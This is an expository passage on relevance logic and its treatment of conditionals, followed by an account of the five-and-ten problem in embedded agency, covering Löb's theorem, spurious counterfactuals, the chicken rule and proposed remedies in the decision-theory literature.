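Anderson and Belnap let us join two statements with "and" only if they depend on the same assumptions. Without this restriction, we could join p and q into "p and q", which depends on assumptions 1 and 2, then take p back out with both numbers attached and complete the forbidden proof. Read finds the restriction implausible, and prefers to distinguish two ways of combining premises, only one of which lets us discard a premise afterwards.

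### Variable sharing

Belnap also proved that if A → B is a theorem of these systems, A and B share at least one propositional variable (a letter such as p or q). The proof uses the idea that if A and B share no letters, we can choose values for the letters in A without affecting B. In a suitable model, we can then always make A true and B not true at the same point.

Both paradoxes of strict implication fail this test, so neither is a theorem. In each of (p ∧ ¬p) → q and p → (q ∨ ¬q), the left side contains only the letter p and the right side only q.

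Variable sharing alone doesn't exclude the paradoxes of material implication, because p appears on both sides of the main arrow in p → (q → p) and ¬p → (p → q). The first fails in R because of the rule about using assumptions, and the second also fails in R. The variable-sharing test doesn't apply directly to the disjunction (p → q) ∨ (q → r), but this formula is not a theorem of R either.

In relevance logic, p → (q → p) is not a theorem, so we can't infer "if the moon is made of cheese, 2+2=4" from "2+2=4" alone. The conditional would need some connection between cheese and arithmetic.

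### Giving up disjunctive syllogism

Since relevance logicians reject explosion, they have to say where C.I. Lewis's argument goes wrong. William Parry rejected addition because he thought a conclusion shouldn't introduce new subject matter. But it's hard to see what could be more relevant to "p or q" than p. Neil Tennant accepts every step but denies that we can always chain valid steps together. Anderson and Belnap thought it incredible that B could follow from A, and C from B, without C following from A. They and most other relevance logicians reject the last step, disjunctive syllogism.

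Relevance logicians reject disjunctive syllogism partly because "p or q" is equivalent to the material conditional from not-p to q. Disjunctive syllogism is therefore modus ponens for the material conditional, which they don't regard as a real "if".

Belnap also gave a practical reason. Suppose one source tells a database that a flight has landed, another says it hasn't, and every source says the airport is open. From the first source's claim, the database can infer that the flight has landed or the airport is closed. Since it has also been told that the flight hasn't landed, by disjunctive syllogism it would report that the airport is closed, which no source claimed.

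David Lewis preferred to keep classical logic and divide inconsistent information into consistent fragments. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east to west, that the railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never used all three beliefs together, so their inconsistency did not commit him to believing everything. MacFarlane notes that dividing a database is harder, because grouping its entries by source might leave fragments too small to yield useful conclusions.

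Disjunctive syllogism is also very common in ordinary reasoning. For example, the keys are in the drawer or my coat, and they aren't in the drawer, so they're in my coat. Anderson and Belnap called it a mistake "such as only a dog would make", alluding to an ancient story about a dog that sniffs two of three roads and runs down the third without sniffing. In *Relevance*, first published in 1981, Burgess (2009) objects that disjunctive syllogism isn't a "fallacy of relevance" in the traditional sense. His example of such a fallacy is a doctor who rejects William Harvey's theory of the circulation of the blood because Galen never taught it and Harvey has no licence to practise in Paris. Both points could be true even if Harvey's theory is true, whereas disjunctive syllogism doesn't seem able to take us from truths to a falsehood.

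Read replies that "or" is ambiguous. In one sense, "p or q" follows from p alone. In another, it means "if not-p, then q", with a relevant "if". Disjunctive syllogism is valid for the second sense, which is the one we normally use when we look for keys. C.I. Lewis's argument needs the first sense at line 4 and the second at line 5. Read compares a canteen sign offering "cereal or fruit juice", meaning you can't have both. If we ignored the ambiguity, we could infer "p or q" from p, and then infer not-q from "p or q" and p, so any two statements would be incompatible.

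This diagnosis fits Edgington's example of the clock, where my only ground for "it's eight or eleven" is that it's eight. But it's less convincing when someone passes an "or" statement on to someone else. Suppose a quizmaster sees a king and announces, "It's an ace or a king." A player who later learns that it isn't an ace can surely conclude that it's a king, even though the quizmaster's only ground for the statement was that it's a king. Read could say that the player has grounds for the stronger "or", because she would trust the quizmaster whichever card it was. The quizmaster and the player would then mean different things by the same sentence.

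Other relevance logicians try to recover the useful cases of disjunctive syllogism. Mortensen, in *Reply to Burgess and to Read*, claims that it is reliable within particular theories, not that it is valid. In the relevance logics R and E, whenever "p or q" and not-p are both theorems, q is a theorem too. We can also make a relevantly valid inference from "p or q" and not-p to the conclusion that either q is true or p is both true and false. But if we then rule out the contradiction to get q, we are using disjunctive syllogism again.

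### The three-place relation

Peter Geach challenged relevance logicians to describe a situation in which "p or q" is true but p and q are both false. Priest and Richard Routley answered that some statements are both true and false. If p is one of them and q is simply false, then "p or q" and not-p are both true, but q isn't. David Lewis found this unbelievable, though he admitted he had no argument that would persuade someone who accepted it.

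Relevance logicians don't have to believe in true contradictions, however. They can treat worlds with contradictions as impossible ones and use them only to test which inferences are valid. The best-known semantics of this kind is due to Routley and Robert Meyer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* presents it as a generalisation of the semantics for strict implication. A strict conditional is true at a world if, at every world possible relative to it, the antecedent is false or the consequent is true. Routley and Meyer use a relation R between three worlds instead of two:

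A → B holds at a world a exactly when, for all worlds b and c such that Rabc, B is true at c if A is true at b.

If b and c were always the same world, this would be the condition for strict implication, and q → q would be true everywhere. Because b and c can differ, q may be true at b and false at c, which makes q → q false at a. If p is true at a, this gives a counterexample to p → (q → q), another paradox of strict implication. Logical truths have to be true only at a special class of "normal" worlds.

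The semantics also needs a new rule for "not". Each world a has a partner a*, and not-A is true at a if A is false at a*. If p is true at a and false at a*, both p and not-p are true at a. If q is false at a, then a is a counterexample to explosion. It is also a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism, because "p or q" and not-p are both true there.

Critics object that a formal relation doesn't explain implication unless we know what it stands for. In *Relevant Logic, Probabilistic Information, and Conditionals*, Mares (2006) interprets the "worlds" as situations, which usually contain only part of the information about a world. For example, the situation in the room where he works includes facts about him and his dog but not about the weather in Brussels. Some situations contain informational links, such as laws of nature. Rabc means that c contains everything that the links in a allow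 us to infer from b. If a contains Newton's law of gravitation and b contains two pieces of matter, then in c they attract each other.

This gives the relation a natural meaning, and it explains why the truth of 2+2=4 doesn't link it to the moon. It less clearly settles which logic is correct. For example, p → ((p → q) → q) is valid if a and b can always change places in Rabc. R includes this principle, but E doesn't, so Mares needs a reason to think that links and the information we apply them to are interchangeable. Read doubts that any formal semantics can explain what "if" means, and looks to the rules of proof instead.

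### What a false equation implies

Meyer tested relevant implication on mathematics by adding the standard axioms of arithmetic to R. In the resulting system, for particular numbers a, b, c and d, the equation a = b implies c = d if and only if the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. So 0 = 2 implies 0 = 4, because 2 divides 4, but it doesn't imply 0 = 1.

Some familiar paradoxes remain. Since 1 divides every number, 0 = 1 implies every equation, and so does 4 = 5. Since every number divides 0, every equation implies 0 = 0, and 4 = 5 implies 4 = 4. But these implications have real derivations. From 0 = 2 we get 2 = 4 by adding 2 to both sides, and combining the two equations gives 0 = 4. This uses the assumption 0 = 2 twice, which R allows. In weaker systems that count each use separately, a = b implies c = d only if the two differences are equal, so a false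 equation never implies a true one.

Meyer also proved by elementary means that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of his relevant arithmetic. Such a proof would have been remarkable for classical arithmetic, but Meyer's doesn't establish that classical arithmetic is consistent, because relevant arithmetic lacks some of the classical theorems, as he and Harvey Friedman later showed.

### Entailment and counterfactuals

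Relevant implication describes what follows from what, and by itself it doesn't tell us what would happen if something were different. Striking a match doesn't entail that it lights, even when it would light if struck. Treating such cases as relevant implications anyway wouldn't help, because in R, if A implies C, then "A and B" also implies C. If striking the match implied that it lights, then soaking it and striking it would imply that too, which is the same problem the material conditional has.

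Indicatives need something extra too. Jackson's account makes "if Brazil wins the next World Cup, 2+2=4" acceptable, because 2+2=4 has probability 1 whoever wins. Mares avoids this by giving indicatives the truth conditions of relevant implication and introducing a relevant kind of conditional probability. Suppose a die is in the air and I'm wondering whether to toss a coin. The ordinary probability that the die lands above 2, given that I toss the coin, is two in three. Mares's relevant probability is close to zero, because tossing the coin wouldn't make the die land that way. This captures the lack of connection, but anyone betting on the die should still use the ordinary probability.

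Routley and Val Plumwood, and later Mares and André Fuhrmann, added another relation to the Routley–Meyer semantics to handle counterfactuals. In Routley and Plumwood's version, "if A were so, B would be so" is true at a world if B is true at all the worlds the relation picks out for A. Some of those worlds can be impossible, so a counterpossible can be false. The logic of relevant implication doesn't determine which worlds these are, so it leaves open whether 5+6 would be 12 if 5+7 were 13.

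## The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program has to reason about counterpossibles whenever it makes a choice. If the program is deterministic, the action it returns is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the agent acts differently is like supposing that 5+7 is 13. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how such an agent can take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill if it reasons with the material conditional.

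Their example consists of two short programs. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, has the code of both programs and spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

(A=5 → U=x) and (A=10 → U=y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The arrows are material conditionals.

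An agent that chooses this way always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though the method looks sensible and one would expect the agent to find no proof in favour of the $5, since the $10 is worth more.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a suitable formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

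Surprisingly, a consistent system can't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, even though the principle seems safe to accept. Suppose P is "0=1". Since 0 isn't 1, "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1" amounts to "0=1 isn't provable", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0=1, so it is inconsistent.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system has proved "if P is provable, then P". If L were provable, the system could prove the equivalent sentence "if L is provable, then P". It could also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L. Together these give P, so P would be provable and, by our assumption, true. We have shown that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, so P is true. The system can carry out the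 same argument, so it proves P.

To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be "(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0)".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5. Hence A=5.
3. By the universe's program, U=5. Hence A=5 → U=5.
4. The agent returns only one number, so A isn't 10.
5. Since A isn't 10, A=10 → U=0 is vacuously true.
6. By steps 3 and 5, P is true. So if P is provable, then P.
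7. Steps 1 to 6 depend only on the two programs, so the formal system can prove their conclusion. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Only step 5 uses vacuous truth. Every step is valid, and the agent proves nothing false. Because the agent takes the $5, A=10 → U=0 is true, but so is A=10 → U=10, just as both material conditionals about the unstruck match were true. The agent's mistake is using the first conditional to judge what taking the $10 would yield. Demski and Garrabrant call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's choice keeps the conditional true.

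Löb's theorem doesn't cause the trouble by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, a version of Löb's theorem implies that both copies cooperate. That proof is also self-fulfilling, but it contains nothing like step 5.

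Critch needed a new version of the theorem because real searches have to stop. In step 2, P must have a proof short enough for the agent to find. His version replaces "provable" with "provable in at most k symbols" and holds once k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since used the proof assistant Lean to check a bounded version for programs that read each other's code.

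### How the problem came to light

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and gives the first worked example. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent asks what would follow if its program returned one action or another.

Slepnev's agent receives proofs from a separate program and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. Slepnev rigged this program to look only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5, although any other action would yield 10. By the Löbian argument, the program finds a valid proof of this, and the agent takes action 1. Checking that proofs are valid therefore doesn't protect an agent from choosing a worse action.

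Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their example, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. If it instead tried short proofs first and acted on the first one it found about the value of both bills, it would take the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But Slepnev had already pointed out that this protection can fail if the universe runs a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. The genuine proof must then include the calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can skip it and stays about the same length.

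### Trying other conditionals

Grice's defence of the material conditional doesn't help the agent, because the agent proves the conditional itself and acts on it, and no speaker has misled it.

Strict implication fails as well. The output of the agent's program is a fact of arithmetic, so if A=10 is false, it is impossible, and an impossible statement strictly implies every statement. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing" is likewise vacuously true. Conditional probability, which Edgington uses in place of the truth table, is undefined here. If the agent is certain to take the $5, the probability of A=10 is zero, so the probability of U=10 given A=10 is 0/0.

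Relevant implication blocks step 5, since "A isn't 10" doesn't relevantly imply "if A=10, then U=0". The agent could still derive U=10 from A=10, because the universe's program connects them. But it may also be able to prove "if A=10, then U=0" another way. By step 3, U=5. If A=10, then U=10, so 5=10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0=5, and since U=5, U=0. This argument uses the assumption that A=10, and Meyer's relevant arithmetic seems to allow it. Nobody appears to have built a working agent on relevance logic, so it's unclear whether one could avoid such proofs.

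### The chicken rule

Another approach keeps the material conditional and changes the agent. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov, describes an agent that follows three instructions:

1. If you can prove that you won't take some action, take it.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that you can prove follows from taking it.
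3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first instruction is the chicken rule, which Nesov proposed. The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a proof exists, so no real computer could run the agent exactly.

If the agent's formal system proved that the agent won't take the $10, the chicken rule would make the agent take it, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system proves only truths, so it never proves that the agent won't take the $10. The agent therefore can't derive A=10 → U=0 from the falsity of A=10.

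The agent can't derive that conditional any other way either, because the universe's program already gives A=10 → U=10, and the two conditionals together would imply that A isn't 10. The agent therefore finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10.

If the system is sound, the agent never has to act on the chicken rule, but it can't prove what it will do. An outsider who trusts the system can prove it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

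### Why the search order matters

Benson-Tilsen looked for another way to avoid the problem. The Löbian argument works only if the agent knows enough about which proofs it would find first. Otherwise the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction.

He studied agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed, known order. For each action, the agent keeps the first payoff it can prove, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. If it tests $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, it will take the $5, and it would do the same if the other bill were worth a million dollars.

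The remedy is for the agent to test the highest possible payoff for every action before it tests lower ones. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could vacuously prove that the action has the highest payoff. It would then take an action that it had proved has that payoff. If the payoff is real, the agent has done as well as possible. If it is spurious, the agent has taken an action that it had proved it wouldn't take, which can't happen in a sound system.

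A spuriously low payoff is dangerous because it makes the agent avoid the action, which keeps the antecedent false and the conditional therefore true. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for this class of agents, testing the best outcome first is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the actual payoffs.

This protects an agent only when it is judging its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, apply the same procedure to a program that always chooses "low" when its options are "high", "medium" and "low", with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't choose "medium", and therefore that choosing "medium" would yield 3. If it checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". The procedure can still prove this spurious payoff because its recommendation doesn't change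 what the program does.

Jessica Taylor reached a similar solution using linear logic, a relative of relevance logic in which using a premise consumes it. Her agent has a single starting state that it can exchange for $5 or $10, but not both. It can infer what its program returned only after acting.

Suppose the agent somehow learned in advance that its program returns "five". It could then prove that taking the $10 leads to a contradiction, and derive a payoff of $1,000,000 from that contradiction. Since it wants the highest payoff it can guarantee, it would take the $10, so what it had learned would be false. Taylor wrote that this solution is essentially the same as Benson-Tilsen's. Taylor's logic still allows explosion, so the agent seems to be protected by seeking the highest payoff, not by using up premises.

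### The worlds where the agent acts differently

Fallenstein later objected that these methods can still give the wrong payoff for an untaken action. If a system can't prove that the agent won't take an action, then its axioms have a model (a structure in which they are all true) where the agent does take it. Some models of arithmetic contain infinitely large numbers besides the ordinary ones, and some of these can count, within the model, as proofs of statements that have no real proof. In the models where the agent takes an action it doesn't really take, there is such a "proof" that it won't, and the agent takes the action to contradict that "proof".

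Suppose one option always pays $5. The second pays $10, unless it's provable that the agent won't choose it, in which case it pays nothing. Choosing the second option would bring $10, since a sound system can't prove that the agent won't do what it does. But Fallenstein showed that an agent that uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and searches for the best outcome first takes the $5. In every model of those axioms where it chooses the second option, there is a "proof" that it won't, so the payoff is zero.

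The conditional "if I choose the second option, I get nothing" isn't vacuous here, because the agent chooses that option in some models, but those are the wrong models for judging the conditional. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis faced a similar difficulty in saying which possible worlds are closest.

### Uncertainty, exploration and modest goals

Making the agent uncertain about its own actions doesn't reliably solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would also have other bad results. Having the agent occasionally try each action gives it evidence about what that action leads to, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an exploring agent that still takes the $10 when it would earn far more if it predictably took the $5.

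Recent work on agents that predict their own actions faces a related problem. A joint model of an agent and its environment predicts what both will do. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) explains that such a model doesn't predict which observations would follow from each action the agent might take.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of the idealised learning agent AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together. It gives every possible action some probability, so it never has to divide by zero. But they proved that it can fail to learn an environment that returns its action as its reward, much like the universe in the five-and-ten problem. Their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a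 sequence itself. They also found that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one fixes the failure in deterministic environments.

An agent can avoid the original problem by not comparing its options. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) considers an agent that acts once it has proved that some action is good enough, for example that it yields at least $7. The agent relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, so the antecedent is true.

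The problem returns if the agent has a fallback option and switches whenever it proves that another option is better. If its fallback is the $10, it might prove "if I take the $10, I get $1" and take the $5 instead. The conditional is then vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the $10.

### Bonanno's two taps

Bonanno argues in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (2020) that people can choose well with material conditionals, provided they regard every available action as possible. In his example, Bob wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The right tap is marked "c" and the left tap has no label. Bob assumes that "c" means cold, so he considers two worlds possible, one where he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and one where he turns the right tap and gets cold water.

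In Bonanno's account, Bob believes a conditional if it's true in every world he considers possible. Suppose he considers two worlds possible. In the first he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and in the second he doesn't turn it. "If I turn the left tap, I'll get hot water" is true in both worlds, though only vacuously in the second. "If I turn the left tap, I'll get cold water" is false in the first world, so Bob doesn't believe it. He wants hot water, so he turns the left tap. But he is in Italy, where "c" stands for *caldo*, meaning hot, and he gets cold water. His mistake comes from a false belief about the plumbing, not from using the material conditional.

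The material conditional would mislead Bob if he were already certain that he would turn the left tap. The only world he considered possible would then be one where he turns the left tap, so he would believe both that the right tap would give hot water and that it would give cold. Bonanno rules this out by assumption, citing several philosophers who hold that people can't deliberate about a choice while already knowing what they will choose. He accepts that, as a result, Bob can't know in advance that he'll choose rationally.

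Under the chicken rule, an agent that can read its own code satisfies something close to Bonanno's assumption. There is no action that the agent can prove it won't take, so each action occurs in some model of its axioms, much as each tap is turned in some world that Bob considers possible.

But Bonanno also assumes a function that gives the outcome for every combination of plumbing and action. The world where Bob turns the right tap is therefore an ordinary world with the same pipes. The chicken rule guarantees only that the agent takes the action in some model, and in Fallenstein's example the payoff in those models is wrong.
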